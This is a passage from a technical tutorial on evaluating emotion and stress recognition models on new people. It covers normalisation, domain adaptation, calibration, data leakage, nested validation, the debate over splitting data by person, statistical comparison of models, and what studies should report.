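The simplest use of unlabelled data is to rescale each person's signals by their own average and spread. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021) tested this in *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* by rescaling the encoder's features with either the training group's statistics (global normalisation) or each speaker's own. The test speakers were new in both cases.

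| Dataset | Global normalisation | Per-speaker normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS (7 emotions) | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| IEMOCAP (4 emotions) | 65.8% | 67.2% |

The figures are average recall. The gain of 8.6 points on RAVDESS means the features still contained a lot of information about individual voices. Pepino and colleagues think the gain was larger there than on IEMOCAP because RAVDESS actors all say the same two sentences, so little except emotion varies once the speaker's average is removed. In IEMOCAP the words vary too. But the RAVDESS test set had only two actors, and another pair could give a quite different gain.

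Baah-Mensah and Owusu call the 84.3% score leaked because the test speakers' statistics include the test clips. That seems too harsh if the score is reported as using unlabelled clips from the test speakers, since the calculation uses no emotion labels. But it can't count as a score for a speaker the system has never heard, such as someone saying their first sentence to a voice assistant, because there is no average to subtract yet.

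There is also a less obvious problem, which concerns the mix of emotions in the recording. Take the simple model of a sensor reading, $x = a + b\,e$, with $e = 0$ for calm and $e = 1$ for stressed, and suppose the person is stressed for a share $p$ of the recording. Their average reading is $a + bp$ and their spread (standard deviation) is $|b|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the normalised reading is

$$z = \frac{x - (a + bp)}{|b|\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \pm\frac{e - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

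with a minus sign if the reading falls under stress. The offset $a$ and the size of the gain $b$ have gone, as intended, though a reversed response remains reversed. But $p$ is still there. In WESAD, about 30% of the windows are stress, so ignoring noise, a calm reading becomes −0.65 and a stressed one 1.53. A classifier would put its cut-off about halfway, at 0.44. Now suppose that a user is stressed for 90% of a bad week. Their calm readings become −3 and their stressed ones 0.33, which is below the cut-off, so the model would never report stress. Laboratory studies don't reveal this failure because every participant goes through much the same mix of conditions.

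Measuring the average during rest avoids the problem. Miranda, Canabal and colleagues (2021), in *Fear Recognition for Women Using a Reduced Set of Physiological Signals*, rescaled each new person's data with all of that person's recordings, but propose using the recovery periods between videos instead. A device in daily use would then have to detect when its user was at rest, which is itself a kind of label.

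### With unlabelled recordings: domain adaptation

Normalisation corrects each feature separately. Domain adaptation trains the network itself so that the new person's features, taken together, become hard to distinguish from those of the training subjects. One common version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has three parts. An encoder $F$ turns a window into features, a classifier $C$ predicts the emotion from them, and a discriminator $D$ guesses whether the window came from the training subjects or the new person. Let $L_y$ be the classifier's error and $L_d$ the discriminator's error. With weights $\theta_F$, $\theta_C$ and $\theta_D$, the objective is

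$$\min_{\theta_F,\,\theta_C}\ \max_{\theta_D}\ \ L_y(\theta_F, \theta_C) - \lambda\, L_d(\theta_F, \theta_D),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much confusing the discriminator counts relative to recognising emotion. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder processes a batch of labelled windows from the training subjects and unlabelled windows from the new person.
2. The program calculates $L_y$ on the labelled windows only, and $L_d$ on all of them.
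3. It updates the classifier to reduce $L_y$ and the discriminator to reduce $L_d$.
4. It updates the encoder to reduce $L_y$ and increase $L_d$, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_F}\right).$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ comes from a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. A single training pass can then improve the discriminator while training the encoder to produce features that lower the discriminator's accuracy, ideally to chance.

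Even when the discriminator can't tell the new person's data from everyone else's, the predicted emotions can still be wrong. The new person's data has no labels, so nothing stops the encoder from placing their happy windows among other people's sad ones. The objective also relies on both sides having a similar mix of emotions. If the new person was calm throughout, the encoder can meet the objective only by placing some of their calm windows among other people's stressed ones.

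There is a further choice about how to treat the training subjects. Li and colleagues warn that pooling them into one group can average out the patterns that distinguish emotions, since the subjects differ from one another as well. Multi-source methods instead align each training subject $i$ with the new person separately, which gives one predictor $p_i$ per subject, and combine the answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \mid x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

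The weights can be equal, or larger for subjects whose signals resemble the new person's. Giving dissimilar subjects less weight is meant to prevent negative transfer, where their data makes the predictions worse.

LibEER includes DANN; DAN, which matches feature statistics instead of using a discriminator; and MS-MDA, a multi-source method. DGCNN, a graph network without adaptation, is a useful comparison. The table gives accuracy on new people. The first column of scores follows the original procedure, which trains on 14 people and has no validation set. The other columns follow the benchmark's rules.

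| Method | SEED, original recipe | SEED | SEED-IV | DEAP, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 76.3% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 36.9% |
| DANN | 77.4% | 63.9% | 25.6% | 49.3% |
| MS-MDA | 89.7% | 64.0% | 56.1% | 26.5% |
| DGCNN (no adaptation) | – | 60.9% | 42.5% | 49.9% |

Under the benchmark's rules, adaptation brings no consistent gain. MS-MDA beats DGCNN by 14 points on SEED-IV and by three on SEED, which has only three test subjects. On DEAP arousal, a two-class task, MS-MDA scores 26.5%, far below chance. It may have matched one group's "high" with the other's "low", or learned to favor one answer that was wrong for the test group. DANN is nearly the best on SEED but at chance on SEED-IV. Liu and colleagues note that two other networks with built-in adaptation, BiDANN and R2G-STNN, ranked second and third overall on new people. They conclude that adaptation needs to be combined with a network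 that models how EEG varies over time and across the scalp.

Researchers usually report these scores as "cross-subject", which is accurate in that training uses no labels from the new person. But domain adaptation does train on that person's signals, and in benchmarks these are typically the same windows that researchers later score. On SEED, that means about an hour of recording, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative clips. A live system would have none of this data when the first clip started. It would be fairer to adapt on one day's recording and test on the next day's, or to adapt on the early clips and test only on later ones.

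### Retrieval from the person's own history

*Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) compares several kinds of access to a new person's data, using wrist-sensor recordings from WESAD. The models distinguish baseline, stress and amusement, and are tested with LOSO. For each 60-second window, the method searches the same person's recording for the 16 most similar windows, which have no labels. It measures similarity with a frozen model that other researchers had pretrained on general time series or speech. A small network condenses the 16 windows into a summary, which adjusts the features of a stress classifier trained on other people.

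| What the method used from the new person | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without retrieval | 84.0% | 0.771 |
| Retrieval from other people's recordings only | 78.9% | 0.632 |
| Retrieval from the person's earlier windows and other people's | 87.3% | 0.812 |
| Retrieval from the person's whole recording | 87.9% | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuning on about 8 of their labelled windows | 88.1% | 0.849 |
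| Fine-tuning on about 40 of their labelled windows | 96.2% | 0.951 |

Earlier windows alone gave nearly the full benefit of retrieval, which is encouraging for live use. But without any history from the user, the method was five points worse than the plain classifier, so a device should probably switch retrieval on only after the user has worn it for a while. The history also has to include the relevant states. When the experiment moved to a new condition, the person had no earlier windows from it, so the method used more windows from other people's recordings. Their share rose to about 70% at the first such change.

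Every row, including the baseline, uses some data from the new person. Simon and Chetouani first rescaled each user's signals with that user's own average and spread. The 84.0% and the 78.9% for a user with "no history" therefore both rely on unlabelled data from the person being tested. The score for someone's first minutes with the device could be lower than either.

Retrieval raised accuracy for about 71% of users, averaged over five runs, with a median gain of 3.2 points. When the search database was filled with recordings from K-EmoCon, a dataset of people debating, the score returned to 83.5%, about the same as the baseline. In that case, the classifier had learned to make little use of the retrieved windows.

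### With a few labelled examples

The last two rows of the WESAD table show fine-tuning, which starts from the model trained on the other 14 people and adjusts it with a few of the new person's labelled windows. Accuracy rises from 84.0% with no labels to 88.1% with eight and 96.2% with 40, but overlapping windows may account for much of the gain. Each window lasts 60 seconds and starts only three seconds after the one before, so it shares data with up to 19 windows on either side. If the calibration windows were a random sample of a person's roughly 736 windows, about a third of the test windows overlapped with at least one of the eight, and nearly 90% with at least one of the 40.

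Each WESAD participant took the stress test once, so even without overlap, the calibration and test examples of stress would come from the same few minutes. In *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification*, Oliver and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against treating personal results from a single session as evidence about later sessions.

Another option is to train only on the new person. EEG-FM-Compass compared this with LOSO, giving each personal model a small labelled sample. Its clearest figures come from tasks other than emotion recognition. When people imagined movements, a classical method without a neural network scored 38.2% when trained on others and 60.6% when trained on fewer than 30 trials per class from the person. In a task based on the brain's response to target stimuli, EEGNet instead fell from 78.4% to 69.0% when trained on only a tenth of one session from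 the person. A small sample from the new person is therefore not always better than a larger one from other people. For SEED, EEG-FM-Compass calibrated on one whole film clip per emotion and tested on other clips, so neighbouring windows from the same clip could not appear in both sets.

The few labelled examples that "few-shot" refers to come from the new person in EEG-FM-Compass, but from the training subjects in Lu and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark's results therefore concern how much labelled data a researcher needs from other people when the new person supplies none.

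Leakage can also distort comparisons of personal and general models. Miranda and colleagues used data from 12 women in MAHNOB-HCI to distinguish fear from everything else. Personal models reached 96.3% accuracy, and the general model reached 76.7% on new people. One participant's results undermine this gap as evidence for personal models. Only five of her 100 windows showed fear, and all five came from one video because each video gave five windows. The best personal model recognised all five. This was possible only if its training data included windows from that same video, because no other video contained examples of her fear.

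### Mood and stress in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people provide labels over days or weeks, and the hard part is predicting a new day. *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026) reports personal models trained on 75% of each participant's data and tested on the rest, as well as one model for everybody. When the researchers held out a whole day at a time for the personal models, mood accuracy dropped sharply to below 40%. They attribute the drop to the lack of similar examples from the test day in the training data. A personal model that needs examples from the same day is of little use for predicting mood, so comparing it with a general model when training and test data come from the same days would unfairly favour the personal model.

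*AdaptStress* (2026) predicts stress scores from Garmin watches and keeps updating its model as data arrive. One participant's scores were usually about 25 to 30, while two others' were usually between 50 and 70. A model can get close to everyone's scores by learning each person's usual level, and this personal baseline matched or beat most models in DeMasi and colleagues' phone studies. For the low-scoring participant, the predictions correlated only moderately with the true scores but got the direction of change right 70.5% of the time.

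That figure also needs a baseline. If a person's scores varied independently from one reading to the next, a rule that always predicted a return towards their usual level would be right 75% of the time, because a lower score is likely to follow an unusually high one. Real stress scores persist from one reading to the next, which makes the rule less accurate, so 70.5% may still reflect some skill.

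### A fair test of calibration

Given these problems, a fairly simple test is to train a general model on other people, calibrate it on the new person's early trials, and test it on later trials or, better, on another day. In the toy dataset of three people and four clips, this would mean training on A and B, calibrating on C's two trials from the first Monday, and testing on C's two trials a week later. A and B's recordings of the second Monday's clips should be excluded from training, or the model could succeed by recognising the clips.

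To show how accuracy grows with calibration, the researcher should vary the number of labelled calibration trials $c$ and keep the test trials fixed. Taking extra calibration trials from the test set would change the test set as well as $c$. The researcher should choose the number of fine-tuning passes and other settings through practice runs on the training subjects, treating each subject in turn as new.

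The comparison also needs a baseline that knows only the person's usual label, which it takes from the same $c$ trials. If $A_{cal}(c)$ is the calibrated model's accuracy, $A_{gen}$ the general model's and $A_{usual}(c)$ the baseline's, the useful gain is

$$G(c) = A_{cal}(c) - \max\{A_{gen},\, A_{usual}(c)\}.$$

Without the baseline, a model can seem to adapt to a person's physiology when it has only learned that they rarely report fear. For the woman with five fear windows, always answering "no fear" is correct for 95% of her windows, while the best general model in Miranda and colleagues' study was correct for 80%. That answer misses every instance of fear, so the evaluation should also include recall for each class.

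Her case also shows a practical limit on calibration. If she had set up the device by watching five of the 20 videos, chosen at random, there would have been a three in four chance of missing the frightening one, which would have left the device with no data on her fear.

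## Designing and reporting a cross-subject test

Many errors in published tests come from doing steps in the wrong order, such as selecting features before dividing participants into training and test sets. A researcher who starts from the model's intended use and decides on the split before doing anything else with the data will avoid most of these errors.

### From the intended use to the split

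Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should differ from training data in the same way that future data will. A medical tool that diagnoses new patients should be tested on new people, while one that follows a known patient should be tested on that patient's later records. Affect recognition has similar cases.

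| Intended use | What must be new | How to split |
|---|---|---|
| A stress monitor that works for any buyer | the person | hold out people |
| A monitor that each buyer trains for themselves | the day | train on earlier sessions, test on later ones |
| A recommender that reads reactions to new films | the person and the clip | hold out people and clips together |
| A screening tool for clinics with their own equipment | the person and the site | hold out whole sites, or test on another dataset |

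The pooled-window split suits none of these. Even a personal model would train on windows recorded after the one it has to label, which a device in use can't do.

For a product aimed at new people, the test goes as follows:

1. Write down the intended use, the main score, the trivial baseline and the rules for discarding bad recordings.
2. Divide the people into test groups.
3. For each test group, divide the remaining people into training and validation groups.
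4. Fit everything that learns from data on the training people only, including the averages for rescaling and the ranking of features.
5. Train the model with each candidate setting, and choose the setting that does best on the validation people. The number of epochs counts as a setting.
6. Retrain with that setting on the training and validation people together.
7. Score the test group once.

Filtering each recording with fixed settings can come before the split, because it learns nothing from other people.

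Researchers call this nested validation, because a loop over held-out people for tuning sits inside another loop for scoring. With SEED's 15 people and leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing, the 14 people left after removing test person $i$ might form $K = 5$ validation groups $V_1, \dots, V_5$. If $A_k(h)$ is the accuracy on $V_k$ of a model that trained with setting $h$ on the other validation groups, the researcher chooses

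$$h_i = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k(h).$$

The researcher chooses the setting without using person $i$'s data. The chosen setting may differ from one test person to the next, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than one particular network. To build the product, the researcher repeats the tuning on everyone's data.

Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of dividing EEG data for deep learning and found that nested validation on held-out people was more reliable than the non-nested versions. The non-nested versions leaked data and favoured larger models that had overfitted the validation data.

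Scoring the test people only once is hard with public datasets. In their reply to critics, Saeb and colleagues concede that even if a model never trained on the test people, its developer has often studied their data and may have designed the model around it. DEAP has been public since 2012, so a researcher may choose a network because it worked for the same 32 people in earlier papers. Nested validation can't correct for that. Saeb and colleagues suggest setting aside the test people's data at the start of a large study, or running a preregistered replication.

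### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb and colleagues use walking speed to show how splitting records at random can overstate a model's accuracy on new people. Suppose two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that slow walkers have the disease misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy on new people is about 50%. But if each person supplies ten records and the researcher splits them at random, a model can match each test record to the same person's other records and score 100%.

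They then tried both splits on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. When they split records at random, the error was about 2% however many people they included. When they held people out, the error was 27% after training on one person and testing on another, and 7% after training on 29. Everyone did all six activities, so the gap must come from personal styles of movement or from similar windows in both the training and test sets.

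A simulation let them compare each split with the true error. They generated each measurement $x$ as

$$x = 0.5\,D + b\,U + c\,V + 0.1\,E,$$

where $D$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $U$ is a random offset peculiar to the person, $V$ varies from record to record, and $E$ is common to everyone. When they raised $b$, which makes people differ more, the error on held-out people rose sharply. With few people, the error from the random split barely moved. On ten newly simulated people, the true error was close to the estimate from holding people out and much higher than the estimate from splitting records.

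Among 62 published studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction, 28 split their data by record. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the studies that held people out. The studies had different tasks, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiments provide.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains three pieces debating these conclusions, the last a reply by Saeb's team. Max Little, who reviewed the original paper, objects that holding people out can break cross-validation's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. If each person's records form their own cluster, the held-out person's records come from a distribution missing from the training data. The model then underfits, and its error looks too high.

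Little gives the example of a Parkinson's disease dataset in which each person's distribution of one feature differed from everyone else's. Successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. Little argues that a random split is legitimate when records are this independent.

Splitting by record, so that the same person can appear in both training and test sets, is a legitimate way to estimate the error on more records from the same people. Gaël Varoquaux distinguishes this use from testing on new people with a variable $Z$, the person's identity. If the model is for new people, the expected error has to average over $Z$, so all of a person's data belongs on one side of the split. If the model will follow a known person, the error is conditional on $Z$, and that person's earlier data belongs in training. For new people, the mismatch between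 training and test data that Little describes is part of what the test has to measure, so Saeb and colleagues are right to split by person. Little's assumption that records are independent also fits EEG windows badly, because neighbouring windows drift together. It fits acted speech better, where each clip is a separate recording.

But Little is right that holding out people doesn't make a result sound. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of the disease and still do well on held-out people. Film clips in SEED and body movement in WESAD may be similar confounds. Varoquaux adds that changing the split can measure such a confound but can't remove it. One remedy is to test on a subset of the data where the confound doesn't predict the label. Because older people move more in the scanner, a study of brain scans tested its age predictions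 on scans chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. For stress, researchers could test on calm and stressed windows with matching amounts of movement.

Little also suggests running both splits and investigating any unexpected gap. This is good advice, but with windowed data the comparison needs a third score, from whole held-out trials, to separate leakage from the effect of a new person.

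### The person as the unit of evidence

Suppose a LOSO test on 15 people gives a mean accuracy of 70%, and the standard deviation of the 15 individual scores is 8 points. The 95% interval for the mean is

$$70 \pm t_{14}\,\frac{8}{\sqrt{15}} = 70 \pm 2.14 \times 2.07 = 70 \pm 4.4,$$

where $t_{14}$ is the multiplier for a sample of 15. If each person supplied 200 windows, a researcher might instead treat the test as 3,000 independent guesses and get

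$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{3000}} = 0.016,$$

or ±1.6 points. That figure is much too small. Windows from one person tend to succeed or fail together, and in this example the 3,000 windows say as much about the mean as about 490 independent ones would.

Recording more from the same people narrows the interval very little. Even if the windows within each person were independent, doubling their number to 400 per person would narrow it only from ±4.4 to ±4.2, whereas doubling the number of people to 30 would narrow it to ±3.0.

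Pooling everyone's data can also create or hide an effect. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) gives simulated examples in which each person has their own large offset. In one, two variables were uncorrelated within every person but had a correlation of 0.98 in the pooled data. In another, a difference that was significant in each person was no longer significant after pooling ($p = 0.29$).

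The same caution applies to repeated runs. Suo and colleagues trained 300 networks in their same-session experiment but kept the sample size at 15, the number of participants. They averaged each participant's sessions and rotations, then bootstrapped an interval by drawing 20,000 random samples of participants with replacement. They refer readers to Gil and Hernández-Sabaté (2026), who examine such nested units in measuring performance across subjects. *GRAFT-EEG* (2026) adds datasets as a further level, using five random seeds on each of five datasets. It treats the 25 results as repeated runs on five datasets and resamples both datasets and people to get its interval.

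Many emotion studies don't report enough to judge this uncertainty. Of the experiments that Kukhilava and colleagues reviewed, 43.9% reported a standard deviation for accuracy and 2.9% reported one for F1. Some of those standard deviations were calculated across training epochs, so they measure how much results varied during training, not between people.

### LOSO, grouped folds or a fixed test group

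The three usual designs differ in how many people they use for testing and training. The table assumes ten candidate settings, a standard deviation of 8 points between people, and five inner validation groups (one for the fixed design). The training-run totals include the final run for each test group.

| Design | SEED, 15 people: runs | SEED: 95% margin | FACED, 123 people: runs | FACED: 95% margin |
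|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSO | 765 | ±4.4 | 6,273 | ±1.4 |
| Grouped folds (five for SEED, ten for FACED) | 255 | ±4.4 | 510 | ±1.4 |
| Fixed test group (3 and 23 people) | 11 | ±20 | 11 | ±3.5 |

Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing has the least bias, because each model trains on nearly as many people as the final product would. With grouped folds, each model trains on fewer people, so the test tends to understate accuracy. In Saeb and colleagues' activity data, dividing the 30 people into two groups gave 9% error, compared with 7% for LOSO. The bias should be smaller with five or ten folds.

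Little warns that LOSO estimates vary widely, and Varoquaux advises against leave-one-out, recommending test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. But both LOSO and grouped folds test everyone once, so both give uncertain estimates when the sample has few people. Grouped folds have an advantage when training is unstable, since researchers can repeat them with different groupings and average the results. Averaging makes the estimate depend less on how people were grouped, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from having a small sample.

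Grouped folds are clearly better than LOSO when each person has a single label, as in DAIC-WOZ. One test person is either depressed or not, so a LOSO fold can't give an AUROC or a recall for both classes. Pooling the predictions from all folds would give those scores, but Varoquaux objects that the pooled test sets are no longer independent of the training sets. If each test group includes both depressed and non-depressed people, the scores can be computed within each fold.

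A fixed test group makes sense with a hundred people or more, or with a model that takes a lot of compute to train. It also makes it easiest to keep the test data untouched until the end.

Some studies use a one-to-one design, training on one person and testing on another for every possible pair. Fifteen people make 210 ordered pairs, which could show whose data transfers to whom, but the sample size is still 15.

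### Comparing two models

A gain of three points looks small beside a standard deviation of 8 between people, but much of that spread is common to both models if they find the same people difficult. The researcher should therefore calculate the difference $d_i$ between the models for each person $i$, and put the interval around the mean difference:

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose model B beats model A by an average of 3 points on the same 15 people, and the per-person differences have a standard deviation $s_d$ of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.8 to 5.2, so B is probably better. Treating the two sets of scores as if they came from different people gives an interval from −3 to 9, which is too wide to show which model is better.

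*Geometry-Aware Deep Congruence Networks for Manifold Learning in Cross-Subject Motor Imagery* (2025) recommends this approach for EEG recorded while people imagine movements, where accuracy often varies by 15 to 18 points between people. Its method's gain over one baseline had a p-value of 0.043 in one version of the test and 0.057 in another, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. The paper sensibly advises looking at the size and consistency of the gain as well.

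A comparison of several methods should still give each person one number per method. *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* (2026), which concerns identifying the picture a person is looking at from their EEG, tests six methods on ten people. For each method, it averages each person's gain across six ways of representing the data and several test sizes, then runs a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the ten averages. It corrects the p-values for the six tests.

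Even paired tests usually assume that the differences are independent, but in LOSO on 15 people they aren't, because any two folds share 13 of their 14 training subjects. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this dependence in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. They made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of labels at random in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. Neither model was better on average, so a valid test should find a difference only 5% of the time. After ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test found one about 19% of the time. After 30 repetitions of the ten folds, it found one 77% of the time, because it treated each repetition as new evidence. Of the 210 biomedical studies they examined, 204 used tests that ignore this dependence.

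The simplest correction widens the interval. If the differences have a true variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right),$$

while the sample variance $s_d^2$ estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Dividing one by the other shows that the correct multiplier for $s_d^2$ is $1/n + \rho/(1-\rho)$ instead of $1/n$. The data can't reveal $\rho$, so the corrected t-test assumes that it equals the share of data in each test fold. For LOSO on 15 people that is 1/15, which makes the multiplier $1/15 + 1/14$ and the interval about 44% wider. Model B's gain of 3 points then has an interval from −0.2 to 6.2, so the evidence for B is no longer clear.

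The assumed $\rho$ may be wrong, and Zeng and colleagues tested the correction with five and ten folds, not with LOSO. They prefer their own method, SHARP, which repeatedly splits the sample into random halves and cross-validates separately in each. The halves share no data, so SHARP can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. But 15 people would leave only seven or eight in each half, and they recommend the corrected t-test for small samples. The ±4.4 for a single model's accuracy also doesn't account for the overlap in training people between folds, so it is best read as a minimum.

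An ordinary paired test is valid for a fixed test group that the researchers use only once. It compares two particular trained models, and training them on different people could reverse the result.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell how well the model serves different people and whether anything leaked.

| Report | Details |
|---|---|
| Score for every test person | a plot or table, with the mean and its interval over people |
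| Worst-served people | the mean of the lowest fifth, and how many people fall below the trivial baseline |
| Groups | differences by age, sex and other relevant traits, with intervals |
| Trivial baselines | commonest training label for accuracy, random answers in the training proportions for F1 |
| Shuffled-label control | the whole procedure again, including tuning, with scrambled labels |
| Within-subject score | the same model and windows, with whole trials held out |
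| Access to the test person | any signals or labels from them used in rescaling, adaptation, pretraining or the choice of epoch |
| Model selection | settings and epochs tried, and whose data decided between them |
| Statistics | folds, repetitions, the test, and how many numbers went into it |
| Files | person and trial IDs for each split, predictions and code |

Kukhilava and colleagues recommend pairing baselines with scores. Several of the last items follow Suo and colleagues' minimum record for choosing a checkpoint (which also includes a fixed epoch as a reference) and Zeng and colleagues' advice on statistics. If 5-fold cross-validation runs 100 times, for example, a statistical test might use 100 averages or 500 separate fold scores, and a reader can't judge the p-value without knowing which.

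The people a model classifies least accurately deserve attention, but chance alone can produce low scores. If a model's true accuracy were 70% for each of 15 people, and each person had 20 test trials, the lowest individual score would still average a little over 50%. A second session with the same people would show whether the low scorers stay low.

Measuring differences between groups takes many more people than most emotion datasets have. VitaStress has 18 men and three women, and the score of its best two-class model varied by 11 points between people. With that spread, the margin of error on the difference between men and women would be about ±14 points. Researchers can report the difference from a study that size, but they can't conclude that the model works equally well for both groups.

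When shuffling labels as a control, researchers should shuffle them between people if each person has one label, or between whole trials within each person if each has several. All windows from a trial must get the same shuffled label, or the control will miss a model that recognises trials. Accuracy on new people should then fall to the level of the trivial baseline, and a higher score points to a leak in the procedure.

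When the set of clips is fixed, researchers can add the relabelling test that Xu and Plataniotis used, which sorts the clips into invented groups, each containing a mix of emotions.

### Where the guidelines disagree

The two main software benchmarks for EEG emotion recognition recommend different outer splits. EEGain, by Kukhilava and colleagues, uses LOSO to make the most of small datasets. LibEER, by Liu and colleagues, puts 20% of the people in a single test group. For datasets of 15 to 40 people, EEGain's choice is better because everyone contributes to the score.

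LibEER's validation is stronger because it uses people who are not in the training set. By default, EEGain holds back 20% of the training data for validation and balances the emotion classes, but Kukhilava and colleagues don't mention keeping each person's data on one side of this split. If windows from the same person are in both the training and validation sets, the validation score can be misleading, as it was in the watermelon experiment. Combining EEGain's outer loop with LibEER's separate validation people gives the nested design.

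The 2026 guidance in *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* favours splitting by block or session within a person and reporting every preprocessing step. It recommends removing only frequencies below about 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, to avoid distorting slow brain responses. EEGain removes those below 0.3 Hz on four of its six datasets. But frequencies under 4 Hz carried the strongest leak in the watermelon recordings. Keeping them may help a network memorise its training trials instead of learning emotion, though it doesn't reveal a new person's labels. Researchers could run the test with and without frequencies under 4 Hz and compare the scores on validation people.

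Li and colleagues call testing on unseen people the only valid way to measure how useful a clinical model is to new patients. Their view agrees with that of Saeb and colleagues, but Little's example of age shows that such a test can be necessary without being enough.

### Testing on another dataset

Testing on a dataset from another laboratory changes the equipment and usually the clips as well as the people, so it comes closer than LOSO to how a product would be used. Nearly 90% of the papers in Kukhilava and colleagues' review used only one or two datasets, and researchers who use two often train and test separately on each.

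Research on imagined movements gives an idea of what to expect. Zini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish three imagined movements. It scored 74.9% on new people under LOSO and 64.6% on a different dataset without further training. If the classes were equally common, the model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on the second dataset. Fine-tuning on 20% of each new session raised the score to 81.4%, but that uses labelled data from the people being tested.

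A change of equipment could reduce accuracy far more. In *What Robustness Evaluation Is Needed Toward Practical Usage of EEG Decoding Models?*, Wang and Li scrambled the order of the electrodes in the test data without changing the signals. The accuracy of four networks at distinguishing four imagined movements fell from about 60% to between 26% and 29%, where guessing gives 25%. Removing a random tenth of the electrodes lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points. With half the electrodes removed, accuracy was only 29% to 31%, though Wang and Li describe the networks as reasonably robust to this loss. A product for strangers would probably start from a lower score, because the networks were trained and tested on trials from the same nine people, split at random. Wang and Li regard this split as close to real use.

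An external test can also show whether one method beats another consistently. *GRAFT-EEG* compared two versions of its model on five datasets of imagined movements. One version won with every random seed on four of them, but on the fifth its advantage ranged from −2.0 to +2.4 points depending on the seed. Someone who had only the fifth dataset could have concluded that either version was better. Zeng and colleagues suggest checking whether results agree across datasets when there are two to five, and using a formal test only when there are more than five.

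Emotion datasets are harder to combine. SEED's labels come from the clips and DEAP's from the viewers, and the caps have 62 and 32 electrodes. A researcher could keep only the electrodes that both caps share and reduce the labels to pleasant and unpleasant, at the cost of dropping SEED's neutral trials. The result would still need a reference score. If $A_{P \to Q}$ is the accuracy of a model trained on dataset $P$ and tested on the people in dataset $Q$, and $A_{Q \to Q}$ is the LOSO accuracy within $Q$, then

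$$A_{Q \to Q} - A_{P \to Q}$$

estimates what the model loses by training elsewhere. Subtracting $A_{P \to Q}$ from the LOSO score on $P$ would be misleading, because $Q$ may simply be the harder dataset. On DEAP valence, where networks trained on DEAP itself did no better on new people than a constant answer, even a perfect transfer from SEED would be almost impossible to detect.
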